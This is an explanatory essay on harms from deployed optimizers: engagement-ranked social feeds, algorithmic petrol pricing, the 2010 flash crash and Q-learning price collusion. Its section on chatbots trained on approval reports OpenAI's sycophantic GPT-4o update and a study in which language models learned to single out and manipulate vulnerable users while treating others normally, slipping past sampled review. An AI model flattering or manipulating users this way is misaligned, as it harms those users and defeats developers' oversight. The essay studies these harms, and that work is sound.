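# Where misuse ends and misalignment begins in harms from deployed optimizers

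## Harms with no malicious user and no broken system

A deployed optimizer is software in real use that keeps choosing actions to raise some measured quantity. Social media companies use optimizers to order posts, petrol stations use them to set prices, and investment firms use them to trade. When an optimizer harms someone, people who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) ask what kind of harm it was, because the answer affects who should pay for the damage and who should prevent similar harm in future.

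Harm from software is usually attributed to misuse, where somebody used it for a bad purpose, or to an accident, where it did something its makers never intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, called this division the prevailing approach in the field and objected that it leaves out technology that does damage while working as planned. Their example was the European railway system of 1914, which worked as planned and which nobody misused. Its interlocking timetables pushed governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilising their armies, and on one disputed reading of the history, this helped to start and widen the First World War.

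### Three cases

Twitter, which became X in July 2023, built and ran the algorithm that ordered its users' feeds. In April 2023 the algorithm ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would retweet a tweet, reply to it or linger on it for at least two minutes. The algorithm may have hurt those users. In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 of them for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) and compared the ten tweets the algorithm ranked highest for each person with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. The algorithm's picks expressed more hostility between political camps and left readers feeling worse about the other side. The shift in feeling was small, 0.17 standard deviations, and the researchers measured it only once.

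Software companies began selling AI-based pricing tools widely in the German petrol market in 2017. Stations ran the tools to earn more, and drivers paid the prices. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) found that in areas with two or three stations, margins (the gap between retail and wholesale prices) rose only where every station had adopted the software. An earlier version of the paper (2021) found that margins rose by about 9% on average after a station adopted, and by about 38%, or 3.2 cents a litre, where both stations in a two-station area did. Stations do not announce such purchases, so the economists inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how often, how fast and by how much a station changed its prices. They knew of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the software firms or the petrol brands.

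The flash crash of 6 May 2010 involved many more firms. That afternoon a US mutual fund company set out to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it already held. *Flash Crash Report Points Finger at Wrong Source of Big Trade* (Flood) identified the company as Waddell & Reed and reported that its broker, Barclays Capital, carried out the trade with its own algorithm. The algorithm's instructions were to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume "without regard to price or time", according to a joint report by regulators quoted in *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010). The contract fell 5.1% in about thirteen minutes and rose 6.4% in the next twenty-three.

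Small investors were among those hurt. Many had placed stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell a share once its price drops below a set level, and the fall triggered those orders near the lowest prices. In *Strengthening Our Equity Market Structure*, Schapiro (2010), then chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), cited an estimate that more than $2 billion of these orders were triggered within half an hour. As a hypothetical, she calculated that investors would have lost $200 million if every order had sold at 10% below the day's closing price. The exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 of the most extreme trades.

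One trader in that market, Navinder Singh Sarao in the United Kingdom, did have bad intentions. He ran a program that placed very large sell orders he meant to cancel, a practice called spoofing, which creates a false impression of supply. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, obtained a court order against him. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), he admitted that his orders contributed to an extreme imbalance between sellers and buyers on the day of the crash. They made up between 20% and 29% of all sell orders on the book until he cancelled them at 2:40 p.m. New York time, eight minutes after the fund began to sell. His conduct was plainly misuse, but the fund and its broker had an ordinary commercial reason for what they did.

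### The basic terms

An optimizer's objective is the quantity it raises. The objective is a proxy when it stands in for something harder to measure. For example, Twitter's software could easily record replies, but a company learns whether people were glad to have read a tweet mostly by asking them. A petrol station's profit is not a proxy, because profit is what the owner wants.

Four parties matter: the developer, who builds the system; the operator, who runs it for their own ends; the user, who interacts with it; and third parties, who feel its effects without taking part. Twitter was both developer and operator. Drivers are third parties to the pricing software, although they buy the petrol. The roles in the flash crash are harder to assign. The fund chose what to sell, while the broker (if Flood is right) supplied the algorithm and executed the order, so either could be called the operator.

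Misuse is the deliberate use of a system to cause harm. Some definitions, such as the one in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), add that the use must go against the developer's intent. For example, a fraudster might have a chatbot write two hundred emails impersonating a bank. The fraudster wants the victims' money, the chatbot's developer forbids such use, and blocking that one person would stop the scheme.

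A mistake is harm that a system causes because it lacked information or ability, whatever its objective was. For example, a search assistant might read a forum post joking that sandpaper is the best cure for sunburn, miss the sarcasm and pass the tip on as advice. Nobody would have wanted that result, and a system better at reading tone would have avoided it. Shah and colleagues give a more serious example, in which an AI agent running a power grid doesn't know that a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads the line and burns it out.

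In German areas with two fuel stations, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software. Assad and colleagues interpret this delay as the time the algorithms needed to learn not to undercut each other. If they are right, the software harmed drivers by getting better at its job, so making it more capable would not have helped them.

Misalignment means that a system pursues something its developer would not endorse. "Pursues" is shorthand and does not imply an inner life. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) call an entity an agent whenever it is useful to describe it as having goals, and they include companies and governments as well as software.

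### Goodhart's law

A proxy can track the real goal closely and then stop tracking it once someone optimizes for it. This is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the observation about monetary policy in the 1970s. In an example with invented numbers, a feed has room to show two of six available posts. For each post, the table lists the clicks per thousand views and a score for what readers think afterwards, which is the number per thousand who are glad they saw it minus the number who are sorry.

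| Post | Clicks | Glad minus sorry |
|---|---|---|
| Sports result | 20 | 10 |
| Friend's holiday photographs | 40 | 30 |
| Local news report | 60 | 50 |
| Guide to a tax form | 80 | 60 |
| Insult aimed at a rival party | 100 | 20 |
| False rumour about a rival party | 120 | −30 |

In the first four rows, every rise in clicks comes with a rise in reader satisfaction, so an engineer who looked only at those rows would think clicks were an excellent proxy for satisfaction. Two posts picked at random average 70 clicks and a satisfaction score of about 23. Ranking by clicks selects the insult and the rumour, which raises average clicks to 110 but lowers average satisfaction to −5. The software was not faulty. It searched for the posts with the most clicks, and found them in the part of the range where more clicks no longer meant more satisfaction.

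On the real Twitter, the gap was much smaller. For each tweet, Milli and colleagues asked participants whether they wanted to see more like it. Overall, people slightly preferred the algorithm's selection to the chronological one, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological selection by 0.18. Engagement was therefore a passable proxy for what people said they wanted in general, but a poor one for political tweets.

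The selling algorithm of 2010 also used a proxy, in a looser sense. It tied sales to recent trading volume, so heavy trading served as a sign that the market could absorb more. During the crash, volume per minute was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day, even as willing buyers were disappearing.

### Aligned with whom

The petrol stations' software raised profit, which is what its buyers wanted, so Goodhart's law does not explain the harm to drivers. Because the software served the stations well but not the drivers, whether it was misaligned depends on whose goals we judge it by.

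Korinek and Balwit provide terms for this ambiguity. A system has direct alignment when it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, and social alignment when its goals are consistent with those of society, including everyone it affects. The gap between the two consists of externalities, usually defined as costs that fall on people outside a transaction. Investors whose stop-loss orders were triggered because a fund was hedging its shares clearly fit this definition. The drivers fit it less well because they take part in the sale. Their loss is closer to what economists call a pecuniary externality, an effect that reaches people through market prices.

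Much writing on alignment doesn't specify whose goals count. Korinek and Balwit quote Paul Christiano's definition, under which a system is aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. The pricing software clearly meets this definition. Other writers refer to "our" values or what "we" want, and Korinek and Balwit rightly object that such definitions leave open whether "we" means the operator or all of humanity.

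Twitter's feed shows that one system can serve its operator, its users and other people unequally. Randomised experiments inside the company had found that people spent more time on the platform when their feed was ranked rather than chronological, so the ranking served the operator. It served users less well, at least on politics. A feed that served users better might still fail other people. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the collected tweets by what participants said they wanted, the feed showed less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards the other side. They had only about twenty tweets per person, so a platform with more to choose from might do better.

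Saying that a system should be aligned with everybody doesn't settle the matter either. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) sets out the standard formula, that a system serving several people should maximise the satisfaction of their aggregate preferences. Aggregating them is difficult because, as Condorcet noticed in 1785, a group voting on pairs of options can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which leaves no option on top. Korinek and Balwit therefore use a weaker standard, under which a system violates social alignment only when its choices go against what members of society generally agree on. A system that discriminates against minorities fails that standard, but the standard gives much less guidance on how much political anger a feed should contain.

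### Three facts that decide most disputes

Disputes over how to classify these harms are mostly about what the operator wanted, what it knew, and whether one party acting alone could have prevented the harm.

Korinek and Balwit use two stories to show how much an operator's wishes and knowledge matter in classifying a harm. In both, a man named Mark builds a recommendation model to maximise engagement on a social network, and the model increases political polarization. In the first story, Mark is dismayed to discover this. They class it as a failure of direct alignment, because he gave the system too narrow a goal and got side effects he did not want. In the second, he learns of the polarization and does not change course, which they class as a failure of social alignment. The model and its effects are the same in both stories, so an outsider who could inspect only the code could not tell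 them apart.

What an operator knew can be hard to establish, and finding out can overturn a first diagnosis. After a fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018, commentators blamed the car's vision system, which would make the death the result of a mistake. As Zwetsloot and Dafoe recount, investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched that brake off because they feared an oversensitive car would look bad beside competitors' cars. The operators of the three optimizers may well have known less than Uber's engineers. Platforms rarely observe what users say they want, and a station manager may not know whether the station across the road has bought similar software.

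Zwetsloot and Dafoe also argue that people who think in terms of misuse or accidents look for one person, a malicious user or a careless engineer, whose different behaviour would have made the harm much less likely. In many situations, they argue, changing one person's behaviour would leave the risk about the same. Twitter's feed is not obviously such a situation, because the company could have changed the ranking on its own.

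In the petrol station case, margins did not change where only one of two stations adopted the software, which implies that either station could have protected drivers by refusing to buy it. But neither had a commercial reason to refuse. Whether one party "could have prevented" the harm therefore depends on whether we count steps that no business in that position would be expected to take.

It is disputed whether a more cautious order would have prevented the flash crash. The regulators' account suggests it would have, since it puts the fund's sale at the start of the chain of events. But people close to the trade told Flood that the same algorithm had handled much larger sales without causing a crash, and Eric Hunsader, whose firm Nanex analysed the trading data, blamed other firms for rapidly reselling the contracts. The CFTC stood by its description of the algorithm, but one of its commissioners,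 Chilton (2010), concluded from the regulators' report in *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit".

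## How ranking for engagement can harm users, and what experiments show

Twitter's feed worked much like those on other large platforms. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, Narayanan (2023) reconstructed their common design from company publications, the research literature and internal Facebook documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked. A platform fills a feed in five steps.

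1. A fast, rough filter picks a few hundred candidate posts out of everything the platform could show.
2. For each candidate, a model estimates the probability that this user will like it, comment on it, share it and so on. The estimates rest mainly on how similar users behaved with similar posts.
3. The software multiplies each probability by a weight that staff have chosen for that action, and adds up the results.
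4. It sorts the posts by score, with some adjustments, for instance to stop one author from filling the screen.
5. The platform records what the user does and trains the model on those records, so today's behaviour shapes tomorrow's feed.

As a formula, the third step is:

score = Σ weight(action) × probability(action)

Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a comment has a weight of 15, and the model makes these predictions for two posts:

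| Post | Probability of a like | Probability of a comment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 + 15 × 0.01 = 0.25 |
| B | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.04 + 15 × 0.03 = 0.49 |

Post B ranks first, although its predicted number of likes is less than half of post A's. With these probabilities, B ranks first whenever a comment counts for more than three likes. If users say they prefer A, the order stays the same, because the formula has no term for stated preferences.

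In 2023, Twitter became the first major platform to publish its formula, according to Narayanan's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* X has since changed the weights repeatedly. Hutchinson's *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (2026) lists the weights in the August 2026 code: about 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying a post's link. Post B would still win under those weights, by 0.17 to 0.10. Some weights are negative. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, one user's reading of a later release, puts the weight for a predicted "not interested" at −55.72. Mick also found new labels for posts that fish for replies. The labels are meant to cancel the points those replies would earn, but he couldn't confirm that X had switched the penalty on.

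A company may care most about revenue or long-term satisfaction, but neither goal determines which post the software should show next, whereas engagement provides feedback on every post. According to Narayanan, YouTube's researchers said in 2016 that they trained their system on completed views rather than thumbs-up ratings because they had orders of magnitude more data on views. YouTube had ranked by clicks until 2012, when it switched to another proxy, expected viewing time, after misleading thumbnails spread across the site.

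### Clicking on what one doesn't want

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host. When a guest empties a bowl of crisps, the host concludes that the guest loves crisps and refills the bowl. The guest may have been hoping the host would take it away.

Their model divides a user into an impulsive part and a reflective part, and treats the reflective part's preferences as the real ones. After each post, impulse takes over with probability *p*, and the user scrolls on without deciding to. Otherwise the reflective part chooses whether to stay. After each post, the reflective part still wants more with probability *q*. Once it has had enough, further posts bring it nothing but still take up time.

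Suppose a post is worth 2 units while the user still wants more, the time it takes is worth 1 unit elsewhere, and *q* is 0.8. The user then wants 1/(1 − *q*) = 5 posts on average. After those, the user views another *p*/(1 − *p*) posts on impulse, on average, before the reflective part can stop.

| Chance that impulse takes over (*p*) | Posts wanted | Posts seen | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
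| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 14 | −4 |

As *p* rises from 0 to 0.8, sessions get longer and the user gets less out of them. At 0.9 a visit would leave the user worse off, and because the reflective part decides whether to open the app, the user quits altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues derive the same pattern, in which engagement rises steadily until people abruptly go "cold turkey".

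Longer sessions can also be good for the user. If better posts raised the user's appetite from five to eight, with *p* at 0.5, the session would again last nine posts, but it would be worth 7 units instead of 1. A platform that measures only session length can't tell these two cases apart.

The platform in this model tries to make its users happy and does not seek profit, but it still harms them because it infers their wishes from their behaviour. If the model is right, replacing a profit-seeking operator with a well-meaning one would not be enough to prevent this harm.

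There is some evidence of such a gap on X. Ziv Epstein and colleagues asked 715 American users about 19 personal values, such as humility and hedonism, then compared the posts in each user's algorithmic feed with those from accounts the user followed. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that the algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with a user's values than posts that matched them. The mismatch came mainly from replies. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), but users often wrote them to argue with something they disliked, and the algorithm seemed to learn a lot from them.

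The study was observational, so it can't prove that the reply weight caused the mismatch, but Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, largely conceded that it did. He said the reply predictor had been the biggest contributor to rage bait. This is the same effect that favored post B in the worked example, but across a whole platform. He said the company then multiplied that predictor by 15 for posts by friends, and that this cut rage bait by an order of magnitude.

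I would expect a sceptic to object that what people say about themselves is not obviously truer than what they do.

Someone who claims to value tolerance but spends the evening arguing may enjoy arguing. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that a person's reflective preferences are the ones that count, and surveys of stated preferences rely on the same assumption less openly.

### Changing what the user wants

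In the crisps story, the guest's tastes stay fixed and the host misreads them. A ranking system could also raise its score by changing users' tastes. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger et al., 2020) considers a recommender whose makers judge it by how accurately it predicts clicks. It can become more accurate by modelling people better, as its makers intend, or by making people easier to predict. "Auto-induced distributional shift" is the paper's term for a change in the users or their behaviour caused by the algorithm's own outputs.

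Whether a system learns to exploit the way recommendations change readers' interests depends on how many future clicks its training takes into account. Suppose a gardening post has a 0.10 chance of a click on each of ten visits and doesn't change the reader's interests. A conspiracy video has only a 0.05 chance on the first visit, but it draws the reader into a subject where every later recommendation has a 0.15 chance. Over ten visits, gardening yields 1.0 expected clicks and the conspiracy material yields 0.05 + 9 × 0.15 = 1.4. A system trained on total clicks will pick the conspiracy video even if no engineer thought of manipulating anyone, while a system trained only on the next click will pick the gardening post.

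Training on the next click is not a complete safeguard. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "hidden" when the learner behaves as if it weren't there, and warn that changing the training method can expose it. In their experiments, adding an outer process that tuned the learner exposed the incentive. Platforms' ordinary product tests resemble that outer process. A company that tries several rankers and keeps the one that brings the most people back could end up selecting for changes in users, even if each ranker only predicts the next click.

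The evidence for this mechanism is mostly from simulations. Carroll and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, built a method for predicting, before release, how a recommender would shift its users' preferences. They then penalised recommenders for causing shifts in simulated users' preferences outside a range they had defined as safe, and the penalised recommenders stayed significantly closer to that range. Testing this on real people is harder because, as they acknowledge, nobody has a ground truth for human preferences.

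Better surveys would help a platform that misreads what its users want, but they would not help much if the feed had already changed what users want, since those users might sincerely endorse the result.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In 2017 Facebook's users were liking, commenting and sharing less. In January 2018 the company announced that its News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions". Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, presented this as a step towards users' well-being and said he expected people to spend less time on the site. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) found in internal documents that the company also wanted to reverse the fall in engagement.

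Staff had little more than a month to choose the weights. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries and combined the answers with data from experiments. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, gives the values they settled on for the first half of 2018:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
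| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

The software then multiplied the points by a figure for how close the two people were, such as 0.3 for strangers. A comment counted as significant if it had at least five tokens, which are roughly words. A five-word comment therefore earned thirty times as many points as a like, whether it was an insult or a compliment.

Within the year, staff were documenting the consequences. Jonah Peretti, who ran the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that his most divisive material was spreading best. A list of things that "almost all white people are guilty of saying" drew 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. A November 2018 memo found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and that this was true well beyond BuzzFeed. In Poland, one party's social media team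 estimated that the new ranking had raised the negative share of its posts from 50% to 80%.

Publishers and parties had reasons to blame Facebook for their own choices, and these accounts don't measure what the change did to readers. Facebook's spokesman replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the platform existed. The documents are much better evidence of what the company knew. In spring 2020 it stopped boosting civic and health posts based on how far they were likely to spread through chains of reshares, after tests showed that removing the boost reduced false content. Its integrity team wanted to extend the fix. According to a memo by Anna Stepanov, who briefed Zuckerberg, he was open to testing it but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

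Facebook falls somewhere between Korinek and Balwit's two versions of Mark, one dismayed and one undeterred. It learned of the harm, fixed part of it, and kept the rest of the formula where a fix would have reduced engagement.

Facebook also kept adjusting the weights, with uncertain results. In 2020 it cut the weight on reshares to 1.5, and it later cut the weight on the "angry" reaction to zero. Comments kept a high weight, and Narayanan suspects that this made matters worse, because divisive posts reliably draw comments. He adds that nobody outside the company can know without more internal documents.

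### What happens when researchers change the feed

Experiments can measure the effect on readers more directly. The Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues, published in final form in 2025, reported findings on political hostility and also recorded whose tweets the ranking favoured. Across all participants' top ten tweets, Reuters appeared 518 fewer times in the engagement ranking than in the chronological one, and the *New York Times* 394 fewer times. News agencies post all day, which gives them an advantage in a chronological feed. Elon Musk, the company's owner, appeared 1,236 more times in the engagement ranking, while the next most amplified account gained only 144. A gap that large makes it doubtful that ordinary engagement scoring was the only cause.

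A much larger experiment on Facebook and Instagram found no political effect at all. During the 2020 US election campaign, Guess and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, moved some consenting users to chronological feeds for three months. The samples ran to roughly 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. Those who moved spent substantially less time on the platforms. On Facebook they saw less uncivil content, but on both platforms they saw more political content and more from untrustworthy sources. Their political attitudes did not detectably change, a result that Guess discusses in the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

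An experiment on X had a different result. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned nearly 5,000 active American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more engaged and moved to the right on some questions. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.

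Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, and this asymmetry may explain the Facebook result. The algorithm on X led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off. Guess and colleagues could only test what happens when people leave an algorithmic feed they have already used for years. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* points out that such a test can't show whether early exposure had already affected users. The change in users on X was real and lasting, but a move to the right isn't a harm in itself, and the result doesn't show that the ranker benefited from the change or that anything in its training favoured it.

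Other researchers have reranked only one kind of content. Piccardi and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, did this on X in the summer of 2024 without the company's help. Participants installed a browser extension, and a language model flagged posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. For a week, the extension moved those posts up the feed for some people and down for others. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that the experiment had 1,256 participants and produced a shift comparable to about three years of change in US polarization. The shift was small in absolute terms, at about two points in either direction on a 100-point scale of warmth towards the other party, according to Northeastern Global News.

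*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative rankers against the platforms' defaults on 9,386 adults, whom survey companies recruited between July and October 2024. Four of the rankers were designed to reduce polarization and the fifth to increase knowledge of the news. The experiment found significant effects on polarization, positive experiences and active time, and according to the paper's title, polarization fell without sacrificing engagement. If that result holds up, platforms have less of an excuse for keeping their default rankers than Facebook's managers believed in 2020.

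These results conflict less than they seem to, because a chronological feed and a feed with less hostility are different treatments. Removing the algorithm from Facebook reduced incivility but added untrustworthy news, and the two effects may have offset each other. Still, Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's ranking worsened feelings about political opponents, while Gauthier and colleagues, studying the same platform in the same year, found no significant effect on that kind of polarization after seven weeks. The most likely explanation is that Milli's audit measured people's reactions to particular tweets just after they read them, and that those reactions faded or were too small to detect among everything else affecting their views.

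There is fairly strong evidence that engagement ranking selects more hostile posts, at least for Twitter in 2023, and good evidence that hostile posts make people feel less warmly towards the other party. The evidence that a platform's ranking has made a country more polarized is weak.

### The dispute over teenagers

The participants in these feed experiments were adults, but much of the public worry is about adolescents. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), the psychologist Jonathan Haidt blames smartphones and social media for the rise in teenage depression, anxiety and self-harm that began in the early 2010s. Timing alone is poor evidence for this, since many other things changed in those years.

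In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Braghieri, Levy and Makarin used the fact that Facebook opened to American colleges one group at a time between 2004 and 2006. They compared students who had just gained access with students who had not, and found that access worsened an index of mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations. Other experiments have paid people to stay off social media. Kleinberg and colleagues summarise the results as showing that those who leave are no less happy, and some are happier.

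*The Association Between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use* (Orben and Przybylski, 2019) analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. A 2023 review by the US National Academies concluded that the literature did not show social media changing adolescent health across the population. Haidt and his collaborators reply that averages over all teenagers and all screens hide a stronger link among girls who use social media heavily. But the causation could run the other way, because unhappy teenagers may turn to their phones.

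Even the best evidence of harm doesn't show that ranking caused it. Facebook had no News Feed until September 2006, so an algorithm sorting posts by predicted engagement did not cause the harm to the college students studied. Social comparison could harm users whatever order posts appear in. Lawyers in the trials over addictive design have to separate the effect of the design from the effects of the content and of simply being online, and the research gives them little help.

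### Chatbots trained on approval

Developers can train chatbots on users' reactions, much as they use those reactions to rank posts. During reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more common. The rating usually combines several weighted signals, as a post's score does.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The company believed that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had together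 weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also believed that the user ratings had probably amplified the problem, because people sometimes favour agreeable answers.

OpenAI's tests before the release failed to catch the update's sycophancy. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release, which it later called the wrong decision.

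A thumbs-up is more deliberate than a click, so the split between impulse and reflection doesn't fully explain what went wrong. People can think about an answer, sincerely approve of it and still be worse off for it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect in experiments with 1,604 participants. People who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A developer who tuned a chatbot for ratings or return visits would therefore reward the harmful behaviour.

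Training on approval can also produce something closer to manipulation. Williams, Carroll and colleagues, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), trained language models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom would reward harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable in this way, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else normally. A developer who checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss the manipulation.

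## How pricing algorithms reach high prices without an agreement

Profit is a petrol station's actual goal, whereas a feed's clicks are a proxy, so the harm to drivers needs a different explanation. A program that maximises one station's profit would be expected to undercut the station across the road and take its customers. If two such programs don't undercut each other, either undercutting isn't profitable or the programs haven't learned that it is. Economists disagree about which of these happens.

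### Agreements, shared vendors and separate programs

Sometimes the owners decide to keep prices high and the software carries out their decision. Two online poster shops, for example, might agree to stop undercutting each other and set their repricing programs to match each other's prices to the cent. The software makes their cartel more stable, because members of a cartel are always tempted to sell a little below the agreed price, and a program that checks a partner's price every few minutes leaves little time to profit from doing so.

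Competing landlords can also reach high rents without talking to each other if they hire the same software company. Each landlord sends the company its rents and vacancies and receives a recommended rent for every flat. If the company's program recommended the rents that maximised its clients' combined income, the landlords would charge about what a single owner of all the buildings would charge. A program that maximised each client's income separately could still use the rents that rivals' tenants actually pay, which advertisements often don't show. The US government's case against RealPage, which sells such software, targeted this sharing of information.

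Fisher (2025), a lawyer at the American Antitrust Institute, summarises the defenders' argument that these tools make markets more efficient. Some evidence suggests that rents set by algorithms follow the market more closely, which can mean lower rents in a downturn. In some theoretical models, better forecasts weaken a cartel, because its members see high demand coming and cut their prices to profit from it.

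Most research concerns sellers that each use a separate pricing program. Each seller tells its program to earn as much as possible, and prices end up high even though the sellers have agreed to nothing. A supracompetitive price is one above the level that independent competitors would reach in equilibrium. Tacit collusion is sustained supracompetitive pricing without any agreement or communication between the sellers, though many economists speak of collusion only when the threat of a price war keeps prices up.

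### When undercutting doesn't pay

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, used a simulated market that many later experiments have borrowed. In its basic version, two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 to make. Customers shift gradually towards the cheaper product, and some buy nothing. If the prices are p₁ and p₂, the first seller's share of potential customers is:

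share = e^(4(2 − p₁)) / (e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1)

The 1 in the denominator stands for buying nothing. The seller's profit is its share multiplied by (p₁ − 1), which gives these results:

| First seller's price | Second seller's price | First seller's profit | Second seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.473 | 1.473 | 0.2229 | 0.2229 |
| 1.925 | 1.925 | 0.3375 | 0.3375 |
| 1.662 | 1.925 | 0.4117 | 0.2008 |

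When both sellers charge 1.473, neither can gain by changing its price alone, so this is the competitive price. At 1.925, the two together earn as much as a monopolist who owned both products. But a seller whose rival charges 1.925 can earn more by cutting its own price to 1.662, at least for one period.

If the sellers meet again and again, a threat can remove this temptation. Suppose each charges 1.925 until the other charges less, and from then on charges 1.473 for ever. Economists call this rule a grim trigger. Whether it works depends on the discount factor δ, which is the value today of one unit of profit in the next period. Write πC for the profit when both hold the high price, πD for the profit from a cut, and πN for the competitive profit. Holding the high price is worth πC/(1 − δ) in total. Cutting earns πD once and πN in every later period, which is worth πD + δπN/(1 − δ). Holding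 is at least as good when:

δ ≥ (πD − πC) / (πD − πN)

In this market the threshold for δ is (0.4117 − 0.3375) / (0.4117 − 0.2229), or about 0.39. Calvano and colleagues set δ at 0.95, where holding the high price is worth 6.75 and cutting it is worth about 4.65. With four sellers instead of two, the threshold rises to about 0.56, because a seller who cuts its price can take customers from three rivals instead of one.

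Frequent repricing makes the condition easier to meet. If stations change prices once a week, one that cuts its price can attract extra customers for a week before its rival responds. If the rival's software responds within the hour, the gain from the cut is tiny compared with the loss that follows.

The condition shows only that high prices can last once they are in place. Charging 1.473 forever is also stable, and sellers who can't talk still need a way to reach the same high price and the same threat. People are not very good at this. A review quoted by Calvano and colleagues found that tacit collusion in laboratory experiments was frequent with two sellers, rare with three and almost absent with four or more, although in some later experiments groups of three or four people managed it.

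### How a Q-learning program sets a price

Calvano and colleagues tested whether simple programs could find such an arrangement by trial and error. They used Q-learning, a standard method from the 1980s, and gave the programs no information about demand, the rival or price wars.

A Q-learning program keeps a table of estimates. Each row stands for a situation, which here means the two prices charged in the previous period, and each column stands for a price the program could charge next. With 15 possible prices, there are 225 rows and 3,375 entries. An entry estimates the total discounted profit from charging that price in that situation and choosing well afterwards. After each period, the program updates the one entry it has just used:

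new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this period + δ × highest estimate in the new situation)

The learning rate α sets how much weight the latest experience gets, and it was 0.15 in the researchers' main experiment. Suppose both sellers charged 1.925 last period and the program's estimate for a cut to about 1.66 is 6.00. The program makes the cut and earns 0.41, but because prices have tended to fall after cuts, the highest estimate in the new situation is only 5.50. The updated estimate for the cut is 0.85 × 6.00 + 0.15 × (0.41 + 0.95 × 5.50), or about 5.95. The program is therefore slightly less likely to repeat the cut, although it earned the largest profit available in that period.

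The program also has to try prices that look bad, because otherwise it can't correct a wrong estimate. At first it picks every price at random, and the chance of a random pick then falls over time. In the main experiment, that chance is 67% after 100,000 periods and about 2% after a million.

### What the programs learned

The researchers tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed and ran 1,000 simulated markets for each. They measured the outcome by the profit gain:

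profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The gain runs from 0% at competitive profit to 100% at full monopoly profit. It averaged between 70% and 90% across all combinations. In the main experiment it was 85%, or a profit of about 0.32 per period.

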